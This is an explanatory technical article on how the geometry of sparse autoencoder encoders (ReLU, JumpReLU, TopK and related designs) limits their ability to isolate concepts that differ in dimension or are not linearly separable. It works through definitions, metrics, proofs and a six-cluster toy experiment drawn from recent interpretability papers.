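# Why sparse autoencoders miss concepts of differing dimension and concepts that are not linearly separable

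## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for it to find a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model or an image model. For each token of text or patch of an image, every layer of the larger network computes a long list of numbers. The SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few components drawn from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each component stands for one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or the snout of a dog. SAEs are commonly used in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute inside. They descend from sparse coding, a method Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to model how the brain processes images.

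In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a concept the experimenters had chosen in advance, or at steering a model towards it. They still recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Standard SAEs suit concepts of one simple shape. They do badly with concepts that need different numbers of dimensions and with concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest, which may partly explain the failures.

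### Encoder, decoder and loss

An activation is the vector x that a network computes at one layer for one token or patch. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, it has 4,096 entries. Looking at the entries one by one teaches a person little, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. An SAE therefore looks for better units. Its encoder computes a code

z = g(Wᵀx + b)

and its decoder turns the code back into an estimate of the activation:

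x̂ = Dz + b_d

Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active on an input when its value is above zero. Latent i's score is the dot product of x with column i of W, plus the offset b_i. The score is high when x extends far in that column's direction. The function g then sets most scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its decoder direction dᵢ (column i of D) and adds the results to b_d. If only latents 7 and 12 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is b_d + 2d₇ + 0.5d₁₂.

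Training adjusts W, D and the offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over millions of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty on activity in the code, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The natural penalty is L0, the number of active latents, but it changes only in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The earlier SAEs therefore used L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Because L1 penalizes the size of a value as well as its presence, it pulls every active latent below the value that would give the best reconstruction.

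The code is usually much wider than the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Without a limit on latent activity, a code that wide could copy the activation and reveal nothing. According to Peng and colleagues, sparsity should help because a dataset may cover a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence or image contains only a few.

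### Four activation functions

SAE designs differ mainly in g. Write v for the vector of scores.

- **ReLU** replaces negative scores with zero: g(v) = max(v, 0), entry by entry.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero: g(v) = v·H(v − θ), where H is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. Each latent learns its own θ.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest scores on each input and sets the others to zero.
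- **BatchTopK** keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs, so that k is only the average per input.

Take the scores v = (3.0, 0.4, −1.2, 0.9), with a threshold of 0.5 for every JumpReLU latent and k = 1 for TopK.

| Function | Code | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 0.9) | 3 |
| JumpReLU | (3.0, 0, 0, 0.9) | 2 |
| TopK | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

A much weaker input might produce scores one-tenth as large. ReLU still leaves three latents active. JumpReLU leaves none, since the highest score, 0.3, is below the threshold. TopK still leaves one, because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. BatchTopK, applied to both inputs together with k = 1, keeps the two highest scores overall. These are 3.0 and 0.9, both from the first input, so the second input has no active latents.

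*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs to fix a defect of ReLU. Suppose a latent's score is high when its concept is present and slightly positive on some inputs where the concept is absent. Lowering the offset b_i removes those false alarms, but it also lowers every true value by the same amount. A threshold removes the false alarms without changing the true values. JumpReLU SAEs train on an L0 penalty, with an approximate gradient near the threshold. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because its rule fixes the number of active latents. It goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), and Gao and colleagues brought it to large language models. BatchTopK is harder to use when someone wants to encode a single input without a batch around it. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) solves this by estimating one fixed threshold from earlier batches,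 which turns the trained SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

### Why one direction per concept

The design of a sparse autoencoder is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space and that the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes each such concept as a ray, meaning a fixed direction multiplied by a coefficient.

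A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis explains how they might fit. A high-dimensional space holds a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular, and these interfere with each other very little as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) puts it, provided that only a few concepts are active at a time. An activation then has the form

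x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

with many more directions f than dimensions, and with nearly all the coefficients a equal to zero.

This equation has the same form as the decoder's. If activations really have this form, an SAE whose decoder directions equal the f's and whose latents equal the a's reconstructs them perfectly from a very sparse code. Researchers therefore expected training for both accuracy and sparsity to produce one decoder direction per concept. Some findings encouraged them. For example, in 2024 Anthropic researchers identified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising the latent's value made the model write about the bridge.

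*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are directions, so it gives little assurance that any particular concept is one.

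### Dimension and separability

If a concept need not be a ray, its "dimension" can mean two things. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within it, and its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A ray has dimension 1 in both senses, because one number locates a point on it and one line contains it. A circle also has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle locates a point on it, but its span dimension is 2, because it fits in a plane but not in a line. A filled disc has dimension 2 in both senses. The two dimensions can differ by more than 1, as in a helix, which has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 3.

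An SAE adds decoder directions together, so a fixed set of latents can reproduce a whole concept only if their number is at least the concept's span dimension. More may be needed because latents are never negative. Two directions with non-negative coefficients cover only a wedge of a plane, so a circle around the origin may take more than two. Bhalla and colleagues associate intrinsic dimension with another strategy, in which each latent covers a small region of the concept. A concept with more coordinates has more such regions to cover. The two dimensions are equal for a cloud of points that fills its subspace evenly in all directions, which is how some of the simplest toy tests represent a concept.

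A concept is linearly separable if a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, can have all of the concept's activations on one side and those of every other concept on the other. In symbols, some vector w and number c satisfy w·x > c for every activation of the concept and w·x < c for all the rest. For example, if clusters for cold, mild and hot weather lie in a row along one line, one cut isolates cold and another isolates hot, but isolating mild takes two. Extra dimensions do not help as long as the clusters stay in a row. If the row bends into an arc, a single cut can isolate the middle cluster too, so curvature alone does not prevent separation. A concept is not linearly separable when it overlaps the region formed by filling in all the space between the other concepts.

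The weather example also shows that separability and linear representation are different properties, since temperature has a direction but "mild" is still not separable. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point because it means a ReLU SAE could fail even if the linear representation hypothesis holds. Separability doesn't imply linear representation either, because a classifier may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026). Separability matters for SAEs because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary.

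### How to tell whether an SAE has found a concept

L0 is one of four measures researchers use to judge SAEs. Besides serving as a penalty, it is the standard measure of sparsity. It counts the latents active on an input, and is usually averaged over inputs. For a TopK SAE, L0 equals k by construction, or slightly less if some of the top scores are not positive.

Normalised error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the data. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus this number. Hindupur and colleagues also compute the error separately for each concept and divide it by that concept's own variance. This is sensible because if the variation within a concept makes up 2 per cent of the total, an SAE can lose all of it and the overall error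 rises by only 0.02.

The F1 score measures how well one latent detects one concept. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and it reaches 1 only if the latent is active on the whole concept and on nothing else. Either low precision or low recall can lower the score. A latent that is active on all 100 examples of a concept and on 200 other inputs has precision 1/3, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.5. A latent that is active on 25 of the 100 examples and nowhere else has precision 1, recall 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. The first latent mixes concepts, while the second may be one of four that divide the concept between them without overlap.

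R² applies to toy data that researchers build by adding known parts together. Let m be the true contribution of one part to an activation, m̂ the contribution of some chosen latents, and m̄ the average of m. Then

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

with the sums running over all inputs that contain the part. The result depends on which latents one chooses. Bhalla and colleagues add them one at a time, each time taking the decoder direction that accounts for most of what remains. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group latents into blocks that switch on together, and score the one block whose activity best predicts the part's presence.

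"The SAE missed the concept" can mean several things. If every latent has a low F1, we can conclude only that no single latent matches the concept. A high R² for a group of latents would show that the code contains the concept but spreads it across the group. It is harder to show that the concept is absent from the code. A normalised error of 1 on a concept means that the SAE reconstructs the concept's examples no better than guessing their average would. The SAE has then lost the differences among those examples, but it may still be possible to tell from the code whether the concept is present. To test this directly, one can train a classifier to detect the concept from the entire code.

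Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found a concept. In the extreme case, described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could have a latent for every possible activation, and would reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. A filled disc poses a milder version of the problem, since many different sets of directions in its plane reconstruct it equally well and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, therefore reject the usual practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity.

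Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how well SAEs reconstruct activations with how many of the underlying directions they recover. They built activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the same number of latents and a target L0 of 20. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but its decoder closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, all four designs tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance; TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

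The synthetic test was demanding, because it had twenty active directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs in general recover all the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. But Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values, and these explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs. Their synthetic data also satisfied the linear representation hypothesis exactly. SAEs can therefore miss concepts for reasons unrelated to the concepts' shape, so a test of whether geometry is to blame has to vary the geometry and hold everything else fixed.

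An SAE can fail to capture a concept for two geometric reasons. If no flat boundary separates the concept from others, a latent that is active on one side of a flat boundary must miss part of the concept or also activate on parts of other concepts. If concepts differ in dimension, an SAE that uses the same number of active latents for every input has too few to reconstruct high-dimensional concepts and more than it needs for low-dimensional ones.

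## How does the choice of encoder limit the concepts a single latent can isolate?

Hindupur and colleagues argue that the design of an SAE's encoder, a linear map followed by the function g, determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, and therefore the kind of concept a single latent can match. They derive these regions by rewriting g as a projection, then ask how concepts would have to lie in activation space to fit them. The derivation holds up well, with one qualification about TopK. The conclusion about concepts also depends on a disputable premise about what latents are for.

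### Encoders as projections

A projection moves a vector to the nearest point of some fixed set. Hindupur and colleagues call g a projection nonlinearity if there is a set S of permitted codes such that, for every vector of scores v,

g(v) = the π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S is the non-negative orthant, the set of vectors without negative entries. The squared distance is a sum over entries, so each entry can be minimized separately. For example, the nearest non-negative number to 0.9 is 0.9, and the nearest to −1.2 is 0.

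For TopK, S contains the vectors that have no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones. Setting a score to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the nearest permitted code keeps the k largest positive scores. With k = 1 and the scores from the earlier example, (3.0, 0.4, −1.2, 0.9), keeping the first score gives a squared distance of 2.41, while keeping the last gives 10.6.

JumpReLU doesn't fit the definition on its own. A projection leaves the points of its set where they are, so S would have to be the set of codes that JumpReLU can produce, whose entries are either zero or at least the threshold θ. With θ = 0.5, the nearest such value to a score of 0.4 is 0.5, but JumpReLU returns 0. Hindupur and colleagues therefore write it as a sum:

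JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ·H(v − θ)

The first term is a shifted ReLU. The second contains a shifted step function, which is itself a projection, since H(v) is the vector of zeros and ones nearest to v + ½. For a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to the original score.

Training an SAE then becomes an optimization problem with two levels. Leaving out the decoder's offset, it is

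minimize Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

subject to z = the π in S that minimizes ‖π − (Wᵀx + b)‖²

The outer level is dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, which finds a set of directions D and sparse codes z that reconstruct the activations. In ordinary dictionary learning, an algorithm searches for the best code for each activation. In an SAE, the inner level determines z without using D. The encoder returns the permitted code nearest to the scores, which may not be the code that gives the best reconstruction. Training can adjust W and b to bring the encoder's code closer to the best one, but the encoder can only compute a single linear map followed by g.

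This formulation only restates the training problem. To get predictions, we also need the shapes of the regions, which follow directly from the formulas for g.

### The region where a latent is active

The receptive field of latent i is the set of activations x for which zᵢ > 0. For ReLU it is

{x : wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0}

where wᵢ is column i of W. This is a half-space, everything on one side of a hyperplane. JumpReLU replaces the 0 with θᵢ, which slides the boundary along without bending or tilting it. No other latent appears in the condition, so a wider code, more data or a different sparsity penalty can move the boundary but never change its shape. BatchTopK latents have half-spaces too once the SAE runs with a fixed threshold.

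With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose for now that the latents have no offsets of their own. A set M of k latents holds the top k places wherever

w_m·x > w_q·x for every m in M and every q outside M

A particular set of k latents is selected when each of its scores exceeds each of the other s − k scores, where s is the total number of latents. This gives k(s − k) conditions, each of which restricts x to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying x by any positive number multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region where the set is selected consists of whole rays. It is an unbounded pyramid with its tip at the origin. Each latent belongs to many such sets, so its receptive field is a union of pyramids. Most implementations subtract a learned vector, the pre-encoder bias, from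 x before computing the scores, which moves the tips to that vector. Requiring the scores to be positive adds one more flat cut through the tip.

Such a union can look very different from a half-space. Take three latents in a plane with encoder vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and let k = 2. For inputs within 45 degrees of the positive horizontal axis, the second and third latents both score higher than the first, so the first is inactive. Between 45 and 90 degrees on either side, only one of them scores higher, so the first latent is active. Its receptive field is therefore two wedges with a gap between them.

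The pyramids depend on the missing offsets, however. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, analyse TopK SAEs in which each latent has its own offset bᵢ. The latents with the highest scores are then the ones with the smallest values of

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ, where αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²

because this expression expands to ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and ‖x‖² is the same for every latent. The regions form what geometers call a power diagram, a division of space according to distance from a set of centres, with a separate handicap αᵢ for each centre. For k above 1, each region belongs to a group of k centres.

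Distance can distinguish points that lie in the same direction. If the clusters for cold, mild and hot weather from the earlier example lie at −1, 0 and 1, no single cut isolates mild. Three TopK latents with k = 1 can isolate all three clusters if their encoder weights are −1, 0 and 1 and their offsets are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The latent for mild is then active exactly between −0.5 and 0.5. The restriction to angles therefore comes from leaving out the offsets, not from competition between latents.

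### What each encoder requires of the data

A latent isolates a concept only if its receptive field contains all of that concept's activations and none of any other concept's. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this is possible exactly when the concept is linearly separable. With TopK and no offsets, concepts must lie in different directions from the tip of the pyramids, because two concepts in the same direction at different distances activate the same latents. Hindupur and colleagues call these requirements implicit assumptions about the data. Because k is the same for every input, they add the assumption for TopK that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

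"Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry" uses each encoder's assumptions to work out which kinds of concept it can handle. The paper rates ReLU and JumpReLU as able to handle concepts of differing dimension, because the number of active latents can vary from input to input, but unable to handle concepts that are not linearly separable. It gives TopK the opposite ratings, though TopK handles concepts that are not linearly separable only if an angle separates them. None of the three encoders handles both kinds of concept, so the paper introduces SpaDE, which compares an activation's distances to learned points.

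Some of these ratings are more certain than others. The geometry of a single ReLU latent prevents it from isolating a non-separable concept, however the SAE is trained. A favourable rating means only that an encoder can isolate a concept, not that training will make it do so. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity without referring to concepts, so a latent that could match a concept may learn something else. In one of Hindupur and colleagues' toy tests, on two-dimensional data, TopK achieved an especially low error by using two latents as coordinate axes for every cluster.

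### If several latents may share a concept

To conclude that an SAE cannot identify a concept because no single latent matches it, we must assume that each latent should be active on exactly one concept. Hindupur and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it monosemanticity. Without it, a concept that is not linearly separable may still be easy to read from the code.

The weather example shows how. Give a ReLU SAE two latents, z₁ = max(x + 0.5, 0) and z₂ = max(x − 0.5, 0).

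| Cluster | x | Code (z₁, z₂) | z₁ − 4z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Hot | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

Neither latent isolates "mild" alone, but the boundary z₁ − 4z₂ = 0.25 does. A flat boundary in the space of codes can therefore separate a concept that no flat boundary in activation space can. More generally, any convex region with flat faces is the overlap of several half-spaces, so a group of ReLU latents can mark it out together.

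The half-space result therefore limits individual latents, which still matters in practice because researchers usually interpret an SAE by looking at the inputs that activate one latent at a time. Someone who did this here would find a latent for "not cold" and another for "hot", and might conclude that the SAE did not represent mild weather.

TopK's difficulty with dimension depends less on the premise that a single latent should isolate a concept. Only k latents are active at a time, so a concept that spreads evenly over many more than k dimensions will lose some of its variation, no matter how many latents one examines.

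In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) describe another limit, defined without reference to human concepts. They compare the code an encoder produces with the best sparse code for the same activation. The amortisation gap is the shortfall that results from using one learned function instead of a new search for each input. They prove that an encoder consisting of a linear map and a nonlinearity must have this gap when an activation can combine two or more sources and there are more sources than dimensions. The theorem covers cases in which a better algorithm could recover the sources.

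A ReLU encoder can give the wrong code even when every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. For example, three decoder directions might lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any point between two neighbouring directions is a positive combination of those two and of no other pair, so the best code uses the first direction for every point less than 120 degrees from it on either side. This region is 240 degrees wide, but a ReLU latent can be active only on a half-plane, which spans 180 degrees, so it must give the wrong code for some points. In synthetic tests, O'Neill and colleagues found that more elaborate encoders inferred the true codes substantially better for a small increase in computation.

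Monosemanticity may also not always be the right goal for an SAE trained on this loss. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) calculates how much sparsity or accuracy an SAE loses by being monosemantic. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together. One latent pointing along their sum reconstructs both perfectly with an L0 of 1. If each latent may represent only one concept, the SAE needs an L0 of 2 for the same accuracy, or it leaves a squared error of 1. The paper proves that for SAEs restricted in this way, average L0 and average squared error always add up to the average number of concepts present. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that concepts are perpendicular and are either absent or present at full strength. An SAE whose latents may mix concepts can achieve a lower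 total if the concepts occur together often enough.

They also trained TopK SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty on latents that mixed concepts. Requiring purer latents worsened sparsity, reconstruction or both. A latent that responds to two concepts is therefore weak evidence that its receptive field has the wrong shape, because mixing can lower the loss even where a pure latent is geometrically possible. Hindupur and colleagues avoid this complication by studying only mutually exclusive concepts. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of geometry, but a language model's activations are usually thought to represent several concepts at once.

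### The same functions as one step of sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the same three activation functions by another route. They use the proximal operator of a cost function r,

prox_r(u) = the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + r(v)

which trades closeness to u against the cost of v. If r is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the operator is a projection onto that set, so this account includes projections as a special case.

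Proximal operators appear in a standard algorithm for sparse coding. With a step size of 1, it repeats the update

z ← prox_λR(z − Dᵀ(Dz + b_d − x))

Starting from z = 0, the first update gives prox_λR(Dᵀx − Dᵀb_d). Replace D with a separate trainable matrix W, and −Dᵀb_d with a trainable offset b, and the result is an SAE encoder. The choice of penalty R determines the activation function:

- An L1 penalty on non-negative codes gives ReLU applied to scores lowered by λ, a shift that the trainable offset can absorb.
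- An L0 penalty on non-negative codes gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Keeping a score u costs λ and dropping it costs u²/2, so keeping it pays only above that threshold.
- A limit of k non-zero entries, again on non-negative codes, gives TopK.

JumpReLU, which needed two projections in the earlier account, is a single operator here. The receptive fields do not change, since the functions are the same. The proximal account also shows which step an SAE omits. After the first update, the term DᵀDz begins to correct each score for what the other active latents already explain, but an SAE stops before that correction. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that a standard SAE and ideal dictionary learning coincide when the decoder directions are all perpendicular, because there is nothing to correct. The directions cannot all be perpendicular when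 the code is wider than the activation. Training W separately from D can partly compensate, but the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues implies that it cannot do so fully.

Zhu and colleagues also fault all three functions for forbidding negative values, which means an SAE needs two latents for the two ends of an axis such as male and female. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores of largest magnitude and preserves their signs. They tested it by steering the language model Qwen3-4B towards safer behaviour. At one layer, AbsTopK raised the model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK. These margins are small, and at another layer AbsTopK led JumpReLU by only half a point.

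An AbsTopK latent would do badly on the test that Hindupur and colleagues apply. Without offsets, x and −x activate the same latents, so a latent for gender is active on both "man" and "woman", and only its sign tells them apart. The latent has merged the two concepts if one counts only whether it is active, but has isolated both if one also reads its sign. Whether a latent isolates a concept therefore depends partly on how one reads it.

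### Assumptions in the loss as well as the encoder

Hindupur and colleagues compare their conclusion with a result from research on disentanglement, which tries to recover the separate factors that generated a dataset, such as an object's colour, size and position. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover the true factors unless its design includes assumptions about how the data arose. One difficulty is the symmetry seen earlier in the filled disc. If two independent factors form a perfectly round cloud, no method can tell from the data alone which pair of axes is the true one. Disentanglement researchers later used extra information, such as several views of one object or consecutive frames of a video. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that SAEs could likewise use the relations between tokens in a sentence.

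The comparison is useful but loose, because the two results describe different problems. In the 2019 result, many sets of factors fit the data and nothing in the data picks out the right one, whereas in the half-space argument the encoder rules out the desired solution. SAEs can suffer from both problems. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), in a case study on SAEs, notes that several sparse factorisations can achieve similar values of the loss, so sparsity helps but does not guarantee recovery. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out four conditions for recovery: accurate reconstruction, dense enough data, sufficiently distinct directions for concepts that occur together, and enough variety in these combinations of concepts. A more flexible encoder could help with the first condition, but the second and fourth concern the data.

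The loss also contains assumptions. For an image model, the usual sparsity penalty is a sum over patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this amounts to assuming each patch's concepts are independent of its neighbours'. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. When they added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share latents, recovery of the true concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. They had generated those data with the same kind of spatial structure, so the test shows how much the terms can help when their assumption is correct, but not how often it is correct. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the added terms also made latents match concepts better, but made reconstruction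 somewhat worse.

Dorrell studies which dictionary is optimal under an L1 penalty when the codes can be chosen freely instead of being computed by an encoder. In an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only when another particular latent is active. Since every labrador is a dog, the dictionary cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a latent for labradors. It can replace the general latent with one for each breed, or keep a "dog" latent that is inactive on labradors. That "dog" latent would have low recall for "dog" even if dogs were linearly separable from everything else. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations did appear when the same SAE processed French text or computer code, which it had not been trained to encode, so the condition does not hold automatically.

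Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries concludes that, given enough latents, the L1 penalty favours using one direction per activation. If a reconstruction uses two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing straight at the activation could reach the same point with less total activity, just as a straight path is shorter than one with a bend. Activations that lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share a latent without increasing the loss. If two concepts lie on one ray, one near the offset and the other far from it, giving them separate latents would therefore not reduce the loss, even with a perfect encoder.

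## What happens when no flat boundary separates a concept from the rest?

Hindupur and colleagues tested the half-space limit on artificial two-dimensional data, where a plot can show which points activate a latent. The data contain six concepts. A straight line can separate each of three concepts from the other five, but it cannot do this for the remaining three. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that matched a separable concept perfectly and, as the geometry requires, none that isolated a non-separable one. TopK latents matched both kinds of concept only moderately well, although their receptive fields could in principle have fitted all six.

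### Six clusters in a plane

Each concept is a Gaussian cluster, a round cloud of points that is densest at its centre. The six centres are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, and their distances from it alternate between 1 and 3. If we put one of the inner centres on the horizontal axis, the centres have the following coordinates.

| Cluster | Direction | Distance | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
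| A (inner) | 0° | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B (outer) | 60° | 3 | (1.5, 2.6) |
| C (inner) | 120° | 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| D (outer) | 180° | 3 | (−3, 0) |
| E (inner) | 240° | 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| F (outer) | 300° | 3 | (1.5, −2.6) |

The variance along each axis is 2^−5.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15. The closest centres are 1.7 apart, so a plot would show six distinct clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues generated a million points per cluster and trained SAEs with 128 latents on 70 per cent of them. They varied the sparsity penalty for ReLU and JumpReLU, and k from 4 to 64 for TopK. To compute F1 scores, they took 1,000 points from each cluster and counted a latent as active when its value exceeded 10^−6. For ReLU and JumpReLU the cut-off hardly matters, since a higher one would only shift the latent's boundary.

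### Why no half-plane isolates an inner cluster

In two dimensions, a half-space is a half-plane, and one half-plane can isolate an outer cluster. Along B's direction, B's centre scores 3 and no other centre scores above 0.5, so a cut at 1.75 separates B from the rest by a wide margin.

The same method fails for A. Along A's direction A scores 1, but B and F both score 1.5, because they are so much further out. No other direction works either, since A's centre is a weighted average of the three outer centres:

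(1, 0) = 4/9 × (1.5, 2.6) + 4/9 × (1.5, −2.6) + 1/9 × (−3, 0)

A latent's score is a dot product plus an offset, so the score at A's centre is the same weighted average of the scores at the centres of B, F and D. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those three centres scores as high as A's, whatever the latent's direction and offset. Any half-plane that contains A's centre therefore contains at least one of the other three.

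The convex hull of some points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For the three outer centres, it is the triangle with corners B, D and F, and all three inner centres lie inside it. Each inner cluster has its own direction, but its centre is too close to the origin for a line to separate it from the outer clusters. If A's centre were more than 1.5 from the origin, it would lie outside the triangle, and a line could separate A from the other clusters as long as A's points did not spread back across the triangle's edge.

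The argument also limits the F1 score. All six clusters have the same size and shape, so a half-plane covers at least as large a share of the highest-scoring outer cluster as it does of A. For every point of A that activates the latent, at least one point from another cluster does too. Precision is therefore at most 1/2, and the F1 score is at most 2/3 even with a recall of 1. The half-plane where 0.87x + 0.5y > 0.43 comes very close to this limit because it contains nearly all of A and B and almost nothing else.

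The maximum F1 depends on how common the outer clusters are relative to A. If each outer cluster had r times as many points as A, the same calculation would give a maximum of 2/(2 + r). This is 1/6 when the outer clusters are ten times as common as A, and 0.95 when they are a tenth as common. In the second case, a latent that also covered all of B would look like a nearly perfect detector of A. The F1 for a real concept therefore reflects the concept's frequency as well as its geometry.

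### What the ReLU and JumpReLU latents did

Hindupur and colleagues report that both designs reached an F1 of 1 on the outer cluster they examined. On the inner cluster, F1 tended to increase as they allowed more latents to be active, but it never rose above 0.5.

The reported F1 ceiling of 0.5 is lower than the calculated 2/3, and there are two possible explanations, both guesses. First, the latents may point straight at A, since nothing in training particularly favors the tilted half-plane that leaves out F. If such a latent's boundary passes between A and the clusters on the far side, it is active on all of A, B and F, which gives a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. Second, the paper plots the five best latents together, with a band for their spread, so the best one may have scored somewhat higher than the plotted line. The result is still consistent with the geometry,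 which rules out a score above 2/3.

The paper also compares whole codes by computing the cosine of the angle between the codes of two points, for many pairs of points. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the codes of three different clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm put them in one group. TopK did slightly better, with similarities between pairs of clusters. The merging is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Hindupur and colleagues set the number of groups the algorithm had to form. They calculated that number from the similarities, and for these SAEs it was well below six, so some clusters had to merge.

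The reconstruction errors gave little sign of this. All the SAEs ended training with similar normalised errors, and most reproduced both a cluster's centre and the positions of points within it. Since the decoder computes these positions from the code, the code of an accurate SAE must contain enough information to tell A from the other clusters. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs still encoded A, although none of their latents matched it.

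### Why TopK did poorly on clusters it could have separated

A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its receptive field need not be a half-plane. TopK latents can separate the six clusters well because each cluster lies in its own direction from the origin. If k = 1 and six latents have encoder vectors of equal length pointing at the six centres, each latent is active on a wedge 60 degrees wide that contains more than 99.9 per cent of its cluster.

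The trained TopK SAEs did not reach this solution. Their F1 scores were mediocre and about the same for the inner and outer clusters. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that differences between latents may have lowered the scores, since the best latent captured the outer cluster quite well. But even the best latent's receptive field fit the inner cluster poorly.

A likely reason is that k was never below 4, while two suitable latents can reconstruct any nearby point in a plane. A large k does not in itself prevent latents from isolating clusters. If the 128 encoder vectors have equal lengths and are spread evenly around the circle, each latent is active on a wedge about 360k/128 degrees wide. The width of the wedge and the spread of the cluster then determine the F1 score of a latent that points at A.

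| k | Width of wedge | F1 on cluster A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11° | 0.66 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.90 |
| 16 | 45° | 0.99 |
| 32 | 90° | 1.00 |
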